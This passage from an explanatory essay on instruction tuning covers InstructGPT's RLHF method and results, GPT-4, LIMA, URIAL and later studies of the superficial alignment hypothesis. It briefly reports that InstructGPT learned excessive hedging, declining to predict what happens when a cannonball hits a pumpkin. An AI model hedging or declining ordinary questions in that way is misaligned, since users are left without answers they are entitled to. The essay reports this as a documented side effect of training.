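
The comparison favoured OpenAI's data because its demonstrations answered the same kind of prompts that the test used, though from different customers. Most of those customers were already using an early instruction-following model. The copies trained on FLAN and T0 had no such prompts in their tuning data. On a test of inference and trivia questions, the ranking might well have been different. The result is therefore stronger evidence that training examples should resemble the eventual use than that handwritten responses are inherently better. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) likewise concludes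 that instruction tuning requires a powerful base model and data that is varied and representative enough of what people will later ask.

### A public method without a public success

By the end of 2021, the methods of instruction tuning were public. Sanh and colleagues had released their models and prompts, and Google had published the code for assembling FLAN's training data. Neither project attracted users on anything like the scale ChatGPT later did. That alone is weak evidence about the training data, because both were research projects rather than consumer products. Sanh and colleagues released T0, a fairly small model, to help further research, and Wei and colleagues noted that FLAN was expensive to serve.

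OpenAI's test is stronger evidence because publicity and ease of access played no part in it. OpenAI fine-tuned the same large model it was selling on the academic data, and the result was still only about as good as a well-prompted GPT-3. *The Flan Collection* (2023) later described a larger and more varied mix of academic data that beat the 2021 version of FLAN, often by a wide margin, but again on academic tests.

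The term "instruction tuning" is therefore too broad to describe what GPT-3 lacked. The method was public and inexpensive, but examples that suited ordinary users were scarce, and at first even OpenAI had none. Customers seldom sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3, so OpenAI had to pay contractors to write some before it could train a model that customers would send instructions to.

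## InstructGPT: large preference gains on nearly flat benchmarks

InstructGPT, OpenAI's tuned version of GPT-3, gives the cleanest comparison of any case before ChatGPT, because Ouyang and colleagues tested the original GPT-3 before and after tuning it. People who compared the outputs strongly preferred the tuned model, but its scores on standard tests hardly changed.

### Three stages of training

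OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote responses to about 13,000 requests, most of which they had also made up. In the supervised stage, OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict these responses token by token, with the same objective as in its original training. The training went through the data 16 times. After the first pass, the model got worse at predicting responses it had not seen, which is usually a sign to stop, but contractors rated its output higher after further passes.

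The contractors also ranked outputs. For each of about 33,000 requests, a contractor put between four and nine outputs in order. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion weights that takes in a request and a response and produces a single number. Its training minimises this loss:

loss = −1/C(K, 2) × E[log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))]

Here x is a request, y₁ is the response the contractor preferred, and y₂ is the other response in the pair. r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to request x. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference between two scores into a probability. K is the number of outputs the contractor ranked, and C(K, 2) is the number of pairs they form, from 6 for four outputs to 36 for nine. E is the average over the ranked data. Dividing by the number of pairs keeps a request with nine outputs from counting six times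 as much as a request with four.

If the reward model scores the preferred response one point higher than the other, it predicts a 73% chance that the contractor would choose it (σ(1) = 0.73), and the loss is 0.31. If it scores the preferred response one point lower, the loss is 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so OpenAI shifted all the scores to give the contractors' own responses an average of zero. The finished reward model picked the response that a contractor preferred about 70% of the time, even for contractors whose rankings it had not seen. Two contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

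The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to about 31,000 requests from customers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the weights in small steps to increase this quantity:

objective = E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))] + γ E[log π(z)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model now assigns to its response y, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the model from the supervised stage assigns to the same response. The logarithm of their ratio measures how far the model has moved. Its average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so the term with β is called the KL penalty. OpenAI set β to 0.02. If a response has 100 tokens and the model has become twice as likely to write each of them, the penalty is 0.02 × 100 × log 2, or about 1.4 points. The change improves the total only if the response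 scores more than that much higher.

The penalty is there because the reward model only estimates what people like. Without it, training can push the model towards responses that score well but read badly. Contractors gave poor ratings to models trained with β at 0 or at 2. Setting β to 2 kept the model too close to its starting point.

The final term helps preserve what GPT-3 had already learned. Here z is a piece of text from GPT-3's original training data, and log π(z) is high when the model still predicts that text well. The constant γ, which OpenAI set to 27.8, sets the term's weight. Without the term, the model's score on SQuADv2, a reading test, fell from 69.8 to 52.0, even with examples in the prompt. With the term, it was 69.9. Raising β a hundredfold instead did not restore the score.

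### What the contractors preferred

In the main test, contractors compared responses to requests from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training. They preferred the full-size InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time (±3 points), and 71% of the time (±4 points) when GPT-3 was given the few-shot prompt that won OpenAI's contest. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 with 175 billion.

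This last result means that, on these requests, tuning helped more than making the model over a hundred times larger. OpenAI's previous increase of about that size, from the full GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights to GPT-3, took a little over a year. By this rough comparison, the gain from tuning was equal to at least about a year of earlier progress. The upper limit is unknown because nobody had an untuned model large enough to match the tuned model with 175 billion weights.

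Contractors also answered yes-or-no questions about each output, which depend less on personal taste. InstructGPT attempted the right task and respected explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs, more often than GPT-3 did. Ouyang and colleagues report that on closed tasks, such as summarization, where the response should use only information in the request, the share of outputs with made-up content fell from 41% to 21%.

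Two features of the test could have favoured InstructGPT, and OpenAI checked both. The judges had also produced the training data, so the model might have learned their tastes, but contractors who had produced none of the data had much the same preferences. The requests came from customers who were using an earlier InstructGPT, so they might have suited GPT-3 badly. OpenAI repeated the comparison with requests that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results barely changed.

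A win rate is still a limited measure of usefulness. It doesn't measure how much better a response is, so a model can win 85% of comparisons by being slightly better nearly every time. The contractors also had not sent the requests themselves and could not see how the customers planned to use the responses. A win rate is therefore weaker evidence of usefulness than a trial in which people do real work with the tool.

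### What tuning cost, and what a prompt could do instead

Ouyang and colleagues report that training the full-size InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, 1.6% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that does 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. The supervised model took 4.9, or 0.13%, and contractors already preferred its output to that of GPT-3 with the best prompt. These figures exclude experimental runs and the contractors' pay, but the team says the total cost including those was still a fraction of GPT-3's.

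The amount of new text was smaller still. The contractors' written responses averaged 38 tokens for requests they had made up and 88 for customers' requests. They total about 620,000 tokens, about the length of four or five novels. GPT-3's original training used nearly half a million times as many tokens.

The win rates can also be used to estimate how much of the gain a good prompt could have supplied. Percentages are awkward to subtract because moving from 50% to 60% takes a smaller improvement than moving from 89% to 99%. Log-odds avoid this problem, so a model that wins a share p of comparisons has a lead of log(p / (1 − p)), where log is the natural logarithm. The estimate depends on the assumption that preferences are transitive in a strong sense, meaning that A's lead over B plus B's lead over C equals A's lead over C. The reward model's loss depends on the same assumption.

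| Comparison | Win rate | Lead in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT over plain GPT-3 | 85% | 1.74 |
| InstructGPT over GPT-3 with a good prompt | 71% | 0.90 |
| GPT-3 with a good prompt over plain GPT-3 | about 70% (implied) | 0.84 (implied) |

The prompt alone therefore accounts for 0.84 of the 1.74 gain, or nearly half. Given the margins of error, its share could be anywhere from just over a quarter to just under two thirds. Prompting might also be able to supply a larger share, since this prompt came from such a short contest.

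This half of the gain came from latent capability that a skilled customer could already have used, but the whole gain of 1.74 was new to someone who just typed a request.

### The benchmark scores

The two full-size models look much more alike on standard tests. In this table of Ouyang and colleagues' results, the first four scores are percentages of correct answers, the next three measure how closely the answer's wording matches a reference, and translation uses the BLEU scale.

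| Test | GPT-3, no examples | InstructGPT, no examples | GPT-3, with examples | InstructGPT, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most plausible next sentence (HellaSwag) | 78.1 | 80.7 | 79.1 | 82.0 |
| Positive or negative text (SST) | 89.8 | 90.0 | 94.4 | 93.8 |
| What a pronoun refers to (WSC) | 74.0 | 73.1 | 79.8 | 78.8 |
| Inference (RTE) | 56.3 | 66.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 |
| Conversation about a text (QuAC) | 42.6 | 41.6 | 45.4 | 47.0 |
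| Questions about a text (SQuADv2) | 64.3 | 59.9 | 69.8 | 69.9 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 27.5 | 15.2 | 35.3 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 38.9 | 34.3 | 39.9 | 36.8 |

A crude average over the eight tests falls by 1.2 points without examples in the prompt and rises by 1.6 with them. Most of that rise comes from the inference test, where the tuned model gained 15 points. The untuned 6-billion-weight GPT-3 scored 68.2 on that test with examples, higher than the untuned 175-billion-weight model, so the prompt may have suited the largest GPT-3 unusually badly.

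Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, SQuADv2 and translation. Adding examples to the prompt closes the gap on SQuADv2 and most of the gap on DROP, but InstructGPT still trails by about three points on translation.

The contrast between preferences and benchmarks is sharpest for the small InstructGPT, which has 1.3 billion weights. With examples in the prompt, it scored lower than the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion on all eight tests, and often much lower: 55.9 against 79.1 on HellaSwag, and 27.7 against 39.9 in translation. Contractors still preferred its output because it did what people asked.

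### Why preferences moved and test scores did not

A benchmark prompt already leads a model to answer the question, which is much of what tuning achieves. The DROP prompt, for example, starts with an instruction to answer each question using the passage, followed by the passage, the question and the word "Answer:", so the most likely continuation is an answer. In the version with examples, four more passages with solved questions come first.

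On the multiple-choice tests, the software calculates the probability the model assigns to each option and picks the most probable one. GPT-3 writes nothing, so it can't produce a list of further questions instead of an answer. When the model does write an answer, the software keeps only the first line.

Users supply none of this, and half of the customer requests in OpenAI's test were shorter than 50 tokens, which leaves little room for a worked example. In the made-up example with three skills that multiply, a benchmark gives both models a high score for following requests before the test begins, so their results can differ only through knowledge and writing, which tuning had barely changed.

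Format can also explain part of what looks like lost ability. One DROP question asks which age group had the second most people, and the reference answer is "25 to 44". A model that answers "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44" is right, but only 3 of its 12 words match the reference. Its precision is 0.25 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 score of 0.4. If the tuned model tended to answer in sentences, its score would fall without examples and recover once examples showed it the short form, and the scores did follow this pattern. Ouyang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

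However, format cannot fully explain the contractors' preferences. InstructGPT still won on requests that customers had written for GPT-3, many of which already had a layout that GPT-3 could continue. It also won 71% of the time against GPT-3 with a good prompt. Part of the remaining preference comes from substance, such as less made-up content, and part may come from style.

The instructions to contractors asked for a certain style. In borderline cases they were to consider which output they would "rather receive from a customer assistant". OpenAI had also told them to reward honesty about uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedges too much. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT said there was no way to predict it accurately and listed factors such as the density of the ball. (GPT-3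 said that a pumpkin is a strong magnet.)

Judges may also reward length, since a longer answer can look more thorough. The instructions warned against "overly long or rambling answers", but the team gives no win rates for answers of equal length, so the size of any bias is unknown. Style could easily account for a few of the 85 points, but it is hard to see how it could halve the amount of made-up content.

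### GPT-4 before and after tuning

If this explanation is right, tuning later models should also make little difference on tests that supply the format and a large difference when people simply ask for something. GPT-4, released in March 2023, is a good check. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives average scores on the multiple-choice parts of a set of professional and academic exams: 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% for the model after RLHF. Each prompt included questions from a similar exam with explanations and correct answers, which gave the base model a format to follow.

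OpenAI's announcement *GPT-4* says that the base model needs careful prompting "to even know that it should answer the questions", but that RLHF did not improve its exam results and would have lowered them if OpenAI had not worked to prevent it. Before tuning, the probability that GPT-4 gave to an answer was also a good guide to whether the answer was right, but tuning made it a much poorer one.

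One exception is TruthfulQA, which asks questions that tend to elicit popular mistakes, such as the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. The GPT-4 base model was only slightly better at it than GPT-3.5, while the tuned GPT-4 was far better. InstructGPT had also improved on this test, though by less than an automatic scorer first indicated. These gains make sense because a popular mistake is a likely continuation of a text, and training a model only to predict text does not discourage it.

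The same report allows a comparison between tuning and a better base model. People who judged responses to 5,214 user requests preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 70.2% of the time, a lead of 0.86 in log-odds, which is half the lead that tuning gave InstructGPT over GPT-3. Yet GPT-4 went from around the bottom 10% to around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, and from 70.0% to 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different judges and requests, and OpenAI had improved GPT-4's tuning as well as its base model. Still, the step to GPT-4 changed preferences less than tuning GPT-3 did, even though it greatly raised test scores, which tuning had hardly changed. OpenAI said that the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could be subtle in casual conversation.

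### Base models that beat tuned ones in 2026

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, seems to go further and find that tuning makes models worse. It compared base and tuned versions of models with between 0.6 billion and a trillion weights. Each model had 20 attempts at each problem, which counted as solved if any attempt was right. These are some of the percentages solved on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

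| Model | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Base, 8 examples | Tuned, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3 billion weights | 56.7 | 61.9 | 73.9 | 81.3 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion weights | 90.8 | 58.2 | 95.4 | 91.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6 | 69.9 | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 98.9 | 67.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |

Without examples, the three large base models score about 27 to 33 points higher than the tuned ones. That gap is very weak evidence about the effect of tuning, because the researchers generated the 20 attempts differently for the two kinds of model. For a base model, they started each attempt from a different first token, which produced 20 varied solutions. For a tuned model, they used a setting so close to always picking the likeliest token that the 20 solutions must have been nearly identical.

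This makes a large difference. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, 20 independent attempts will include a right answer 88% of the time, while 20 copies of the same attempt will include one only 10% of the time. The researchers also required tuned models to put their answers in a strict data format, but used a second small model to extract the answers from the base models' output. So the base models had help with the weakness that tuning is meant to fix. Munjal and colleagues acknowledge that they left a comparison with identical sampling to future work.

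The results with eight examples are more useful. Even with their sampling advantage, the large base models led by only 1 to 4 points, close to the tie OpenAI found for GPT-4. On Math-500, a harder set, the base and tuned versions of Kimi K2 scored 93.8% and 94.2%. For some models, the choice of grading software mattered more than the tuning. The base version of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model led by 10.8 points under one grading program and by 0.8 under another, because such programs can reject a correct fraction over how it is typed.

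Munjal and colleagues also report that base models usually did better on a set of medical calculations. Those figures need checking, because the tables give identical scores in all seven categories for two base models of very different sizes, even though only one had an example in its prompt. This looks like a copying error.

With small models, by contrast, tuning can make a large difference. It raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama from 29.0% to 67.2% on Math-500. Today's tuning data often includes large collections of worked maths problems, so the model may have learned new skills rather than become better at showing existing ones. Whether instruction tuning teaches new ability or only brings out existing ability may therefore depend on the recipe.

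### How well "unlocks" describes it

In January 2022, OpenAI said its training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. The nearly flat benchmarks and the small amount of new text support this, as does InstructGPT's behaviour in other languages. Over 96% of the tuning data was in English, but when asked in French for the story about the time-travelling frog, InstructGPT wrote it in French. GPT-3 must have learned French in its original training, and the tuning carried over to it. The transfer was uneven, however. When asked for the same story in Swedish, InstructGPT wrote it mostly in English and kept calling the frog a "groda".

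Describing the tuning as unlocking existing capabilities fits less well for the half of the gain that OpenAI's prompt did not produce. A better prompt might have produced more of it, or the training might have added something. Training surely added the excessive hedging, since contractors rewarded caution and the model learned the habit, and it would be odd to call that an unlocked capability. Researchers later tested the stronger claim, that nearly all of a model's ability comes from its original training, by tuning on far less data.

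InstructGPT is still the best evidence that GPT-3 was missing something that took little compute to add. The base model stayed the same, yet people preferred the further-trained version by a wide margin. The full method has three stages, so the addition is slightly larger than this explanation implies, but the supervised stage alone was enough to beat GPT-3 with a good prompt.

### A quiet release

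InstructGPT's release caused no public sensation. OpenAI put a first instruction-following version on its API as an optional beta in January 2021, and made InstructGPT the default on 27 January 2022. Axios covered the change in a short item, and InfoQ's *OpenAI Introduces InstructGPT Language Model to Follow Human Instructions* (2022) described it as a response to complaints about toxic language and misinformation. OpenAI had similarly presented it as the first time it had applied its alignment research to a product.

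OpenAI said that the models it offered customers through its API used the same human feedback as the paper's models but a slightly different training method. According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on LessWrong, OpenAI later explained that text-davinci-002, a successor built on a better base model, was trained without reinforcement learning. OpenAI had tuned it on contractors' responses and on model outputs that contractors rated 7 out of 7. The next version, text-davinci-003, did use reinforcement learning. The 85% win rate is therefore only an approximate guide to what customers noticed in 2022.

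Even so, a GPT-3 that followed instructions was on sale for 22 months before ChatGPT, and it was the default for the last ten. Few members of the public came across it, since trying InstructGPT directly meant signing up for a service for software developers and finding its test page, which OpenAI called the Playground. Its failure to win over the public in that time therefore doesn't show that tuning alone was not enough.

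## LIMA and URIAL: how little it takes to turn a base model into an assistant

OpenAI tuned GPT-3 using less than 2% of the computing power it took to train the model originally. If the tuning mainly brought out abilities GPT-3 already had, much less tuning should work nearly as well. From 2023 on, researchers tested this on newer base models, first by tuning them on only 1,000 examples, then by using a prompt with no tuning, and then by using three handwritten rules.

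### A thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, called this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", the original training on raw text. Alignment, here the later training to act as an assistant, only teaches the model which formats to use with people. If so, a rather small set of examples should be enough.

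The LIMA team, mostly at Meta, started from a LLaMA base model with 65 billion weights and trained it on 1,000 requests paired with good responses. They used no human rankings or reinforcement learning. The examples included 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short stories. The team wrote another 200 and took 50 from an academic collection. The requests varied widely, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant.

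A thousand examples is somewhat more data than it sounds. LIMA's responses total about 685,000 tokens, slightly more than the 620,000 that OpenAI's contractors wrote for InstructGPT. LIMA used a thirteenth as many examples, but they were much longer, and more than half of the text came from wikiHow articles.

In a test on 300 requests, crowd workers preferred LIMA's response or saw no significant difference in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which had gone through RLHF. These assistants all had different base models, so a fairer comparison was with the same LLaMA model tuned on the 52,000 examples of Alpaca, an earlier project. LIMA usually beat that model. The experiment didn't include the untuned LLaMA, so it doesn't measure how much LIMA's 1,000 examples added.

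Training a smaller LLaMA model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve its scores from an automatic judge, but filtering the examples for quality did. LIMA also needed few examples to learn conversation. None of its original 1,000 examples had more than one exchange, and it failed on 15 of 42 turns in test conversations. After the team added 30 sample dialogues and retrained the model, it failed on 1 of 46. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LIMA was less robust than commercial products, and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak response.

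### A prompt instead of training

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined which words tuning changes. They had a tuned model, such as Llama-2-chat, write a response by always choosing its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and response so far, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token.

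On average over 1,000 requests, the tuned model's token was the base model's most likely token 77.7% of the time and among its three most likely 92.2% of the time. The remaining tokens mostly set the tone or structure, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or belonged to refusals and warnings. The differences were largest at the start of a response and shrank as it went on.

This test made it easier for the base model to match the tuned model, because at every position it continued text that the tuned model had written. Its choice of token would still differ about 22 times in a 100-token response, and when the base model writes by itself, an early difference can turn an answer into a list of further questions.

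Lin and colleagues therefore tried to supply the right start with a prompt called URIAL. It consists of a general description of an assistant and three worked examples, and stays the same for every request. At 671 words, it is about a seventh as long as the prompt Anthropic's researchers used in 2021. The example responses restate the question, give a detailed numbered list and end with a friendly summary. GPT-4 scored the resulting responses from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including helpfulness and factual accuracy, and ChatGPT scored them on a sixth, safety.

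| Model | Method | Helpfulness | Accuracy | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | Request in a simple template | 3.05 | 3.14 | 2.90 |
| | Plain examples | 3.32 | 3.56 | 3.18 |
| | URIAL | 4.22 | 4.16 | 4.33 |
| | Tuned, with RLHF | 4.10 | 4.26 | 4.47 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | URIAL | 4.57 | 4.50 | 4.63 |
| | Tuned | 4.36 | 4.29 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2, 70 billion | Request in a simple template | 3.70 | 3.78 | 3.33 |
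| | URIAL | 4.72 | 4.65 | 4.74 |
| | Tuned, with RLHF | 4.50 | 4.54 | 4.67 |

With the two stronger base models, the prompt did slightly better than the developers' tuning. Plain examples raised the small Llama's helpfulness by only 0.27 points, while URIAL raised it by 1.17, so style made a large difference, at least to GPT-4, the judge. GPT-4 may rate responses that look like its own more highly, although its verdicts agreed with human comparisons 87.8% of the time. The untuned models remained weak at coding and maths, where Lin and colleagues say tuning may still be necessary.

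OpenAI's best prompt for GPT-3 had supplied only about half of the gain from tuning. URIAL probably did so much more partly because its base models were better, and partly because Lin and colleagues modelled their examples on the responses of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which did not exist when OpenAI wrote its prompt.

### Instruction following without instructions

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed the instructions from the training data. They trained one copy of the 7-billion-weight Llama-2 on LIMA's requests and responses as usual, and other copies on data that should have taught much less. An automatic judge compared each of the other copies with the normally tuned one, correcting for response length. A 50% win rate would mean equal quality.

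| What was done to the base model | Win rate against normal tuning |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.4% |
| Training on chess games | 2.1% |
| Training on recipes | 14.6% |
| Training on short Python programs | 16.9% |
| Training on poems | 22.9% |
| Training on school maths problems | 23.7% |
| Three handwritten rules, no training | 24.4% |
| Training on LIMA's responses without the requests | 43.3% |

Training on responses without requests worked almost as well as the normal kind, even though it can't teach a model which response belongs to which request. The base model could evidently match them already. In tests by Hewitt and colleagues, the base model assigned a higher probability to the right response than to a response to some other request 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the tuned model. The base model failed to answer requests because it assigned higher probabilities to other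 continuations than to any good response.

Training on one narrow task also had broad effects. When asked how US states got their names, four of the five models trained this way gave reasonable answers, while the one trained on chess games wrote another chess game.

The three rules test whether the difference between a base model and an assistant is simple. Agreement on most tokens, as Lin and colleagues found, doesn't prove that. A weak chess engine might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, Hewitt and colleagues point out, and it could still be very hard to work out which of the others to change. Their rules multiply the base model's probabilities:

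p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

Here x is the text so far, w is a possible next token, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. One rule makes the response more likely to end as it gets longer. Another makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. The third changes the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts, for example making "I" and "should" less likely because they often appeared in the base model's refusals. Removing any one rule cut the win rate to between 10% and 16%.

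In log-odds, the rules close about 70% of the gap between the base model and the tuned one, and training on responses alone closes about 93%. But the tuned model was small, was tuned on 1,030 examples, and falls far short of ChatGPT. Hewitt and colleagues print three sample answers from the model with rules and consider only one really good, an explanation of how to play kickball. The rules contain no information about kickball, so the explanation must have come from the base model.

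### What the judges missed

Most of this evidence comes from people or models comparing responses, and these judges can miss errors. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained base models with up to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's responses, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

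On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the same kind of training made the models worse. The 7-billion-weight LLaMA's score fell from 17 to 10 and the 13-billion-weight one's from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned LLaMA did so 13% of the time and the tuned one up to 81%. One tuned model's answer about machine-learning algorithms was completely wrong, although it had the same overview, list and closing summary as ChatGPT's.

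This weakens LIMA's evidence more than its hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues' crowd workers could have missed errors too, so a 43% share against GPT-4 is poor evidence of how much LIMA knows. But the hypothesis predicts roughly this result, that training changes style without adding knowledge, and Gudibande and colleagues agree that a model's capabilities come mainly from its original training.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) object to the hypothesis in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They tuned one copy of a Llama-3 model with 8 billion weights on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school maths problems. On the GSM8K maths test, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the maths copy 46.5%. GPT-4o, judging the same responses with the instructions from the LIMA study, preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's 0.24% of the time. Its preferences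 were not measuring ability in maths, since the maths copy got about three times as many answers right.

They also found that scores kept rising with more examples, roughly as a power law:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

P is the score, D is the number of examples, and b is a constant for each model and task. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.6. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full set of 7,500. If the model had lacked only the right format, it should have stopped improving much earlier. But a few thousand worked problems are very little compared with the original training, so the base model must already have had most of what it needed. Raghavendra and colleagues call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification", which seems right for maths.

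Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of the gain is superficial. They adjusted only the last layer of the Llama-2 base models to match the tuned versions' predictions as closely as possible. This layer turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. The earlier layers, which relate the words in a text to each other, stayed the same. They call the part of the gain recovered this way superficial.

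The adjustment recovered all of the improvement in safety and, on average, 78% of the improvement in truthfulness and 58% in maths. Among the models with 7 billion weights, for example, the base model solved 3.7% of the maths problems, the adjusted model 14.0% and the tuned model 23.0%. In one problem the adjusted model set out the steps correctly but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894, while the tuned model got the correct total, 694. By this definition, about two fifths of the gain in maths was not superficial, but another definition could give a very different share.

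### Measuring the missing piece in bits

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, think the dispute has lasted because nobody defined the terms. In their paper for ICML, a machine-learning conference, they propose to measure how much information a model lacks for a task. A task is a set of possible inputs, each with a probability, plus a rule for scoring outputs. Its complexity, given a model, is the length of the shortest program that reaches a certain score with the model's help:

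C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T, with access to θ, ≥ δ }

C(T, δ) is the length of the shortest program P that reaches the required score δ on task T. C(T, δ | θ) is the length of the shortest such program when it can also run the model with weights θ, so it only has to contain what the model is missing. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that for many useful tasks, C(T, δ) is large but C(T, δ | θ) is small.

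No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many short ones and measured their lengths. Each consists of a Python script and either a prompt, some training examples or a set of extra weights. They compress text using the model itself and count its compressed size. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10. They don't count standard software libraries toward the length.

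With an empty prompt, the tested base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, to 72.2%. Most of that program was probably the script, since a script that only runs the model takes 2,952 bits. That leaves about 1,400 bits of actual help, about as much as 30 words of plain text. A similarly short program raised a smaller Olmo model's BLEU score for English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4.

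Getting the best score out of a base model took far more. The 7-billion-weight Olmo needed about 0.6 megabytes to reach its best maths score, 67.6%, and about 3 megabytes for its best score on a test of following instructions. SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, needed 6.2 gigabytes to reach 58.4% in maths. After post-training, SmolLM3's best maths score rose to 82.8%, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits, or just over a kilobyte, hardly improved either model's scores.

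The figure of 6.2 gigabytes, the size of a complete new set of 16-bit weights for SmolLM3, is almost certainly much too high. A program that contained the training data instead of the weights could in principle repeat the training and produce the same weights, and by the researchers' figures the whole maths dataset takes only about 4 megabytes.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this framework to answer Raghavendra and colleagues. A few hundred bytes can be enough for a good score even if the best score takes thousands of examples, so both findings can be true. They also disagree with Chen and colleagues, arguing that there is no reason to count only changes to the last layer as superficial. They show that retraining this layer gives longer programs and lower scores than other methods.

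The first answer is convincing, but it sets no maximum program length or minimum score for the hypothesis to hold. As long as some short program helps a lot, this version of the hypothesis can hardly be false. It also puts no limit on running time. A few lines of code that made a model practise maths against an automatic checker for months would count as a short program, though most people would say the model had learned something.

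Each measured length is an upper bound, because a shorter program might exist. The researchers also couldn't estimate C(T, δ), the complexity without a model, so they can't say how much of the information needed for a task is in the model. Both models' post-training included data related to the maths and instruction-following tests, which could explain part of the drop to a kilobyte. That post-training used about 40 billion tokens per model, over 60,000 times as many as OpenAI's contractors wrote to tune GPT-3.

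Even so, 72.2% from so short a program is strong evidence that base models can do much more than they show when simply asked. However, the measure counts only the finished program, not the work of finding the right 30 words.

### Base models that have already seen assistants

Apart from a small GPT-2 that Gudibande and colleagues also tuned, all of these experiments used base models from 2023 or later. Such models are imperfect stand-ins for the GPT-3 of 2020. The web now contains many conversations with chat assistants, and Gudibande and colleagues got about 90,000 from a single site in 2023. Developers have also begun to add instructions and responses to the pretraining data. A base model trained on thousands of helpful replies needs less tuning or prompting to produce one.

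Hewitt and colleagues saw this problem and repeated their experiments on OLMo, whose developers had not intentionally included instruction data. Training on responses alone gave nearly the same win rate, 43.7%. Deliberately included instruction data is therefore unlikely to explain their result, but conversations copied from the web could still have contributed.

Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, compared how seven base models from three families and their tuned versions explain things by analogy. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. Xu averaged these lists separately for requests for an analogy and requests for a literal explanation, then added the difference between the two averages to the model's internal state while it answered a neutral request. If a model can use this signal, its explanation should contain a better analogy. An automatic judge scored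 the analogy, the fluency and whether the response addressed the question, and combined these into a score from 1 to 5 that is low if any of the three is low.

| Family | Instruction data in original training | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 (3 sizes) | None, by Xu's account | 1.36–1.88 | 3.52–3.90 |
| Llama-3.1 (1 size) | None listed | 2.35 | 3.12 |
| Qwen-2.5 (3 sizes) | Yes, especially late in training | 2.57–3.05 | 3.14–3.23 |

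Xu could extract the signal from every base model, but adding it barely helped the Gemma base models. One Qwen base model came within 0.09 points of its tuned version. The comparison covers only one habit, and the model families differ in many other ways. The Gemma base models also rarely addressed the question, so their low scores are weak evidence about analogies in particular. That failure is the most useful finding for the comparison with GPT-3, because it shows that a base model without instruction data still behaves much as GPT-3 did. The Qwen models are already partly assistants before tuning.

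This may also partly explain why large base models did so well at maths without examples in Munjal and colleagues' 2026 study. For the same reason, URIAL's near-tie with full tuning probably overstates how much a prompt could have helped GPT-3.

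## ChatGPT: what was new in November 2022

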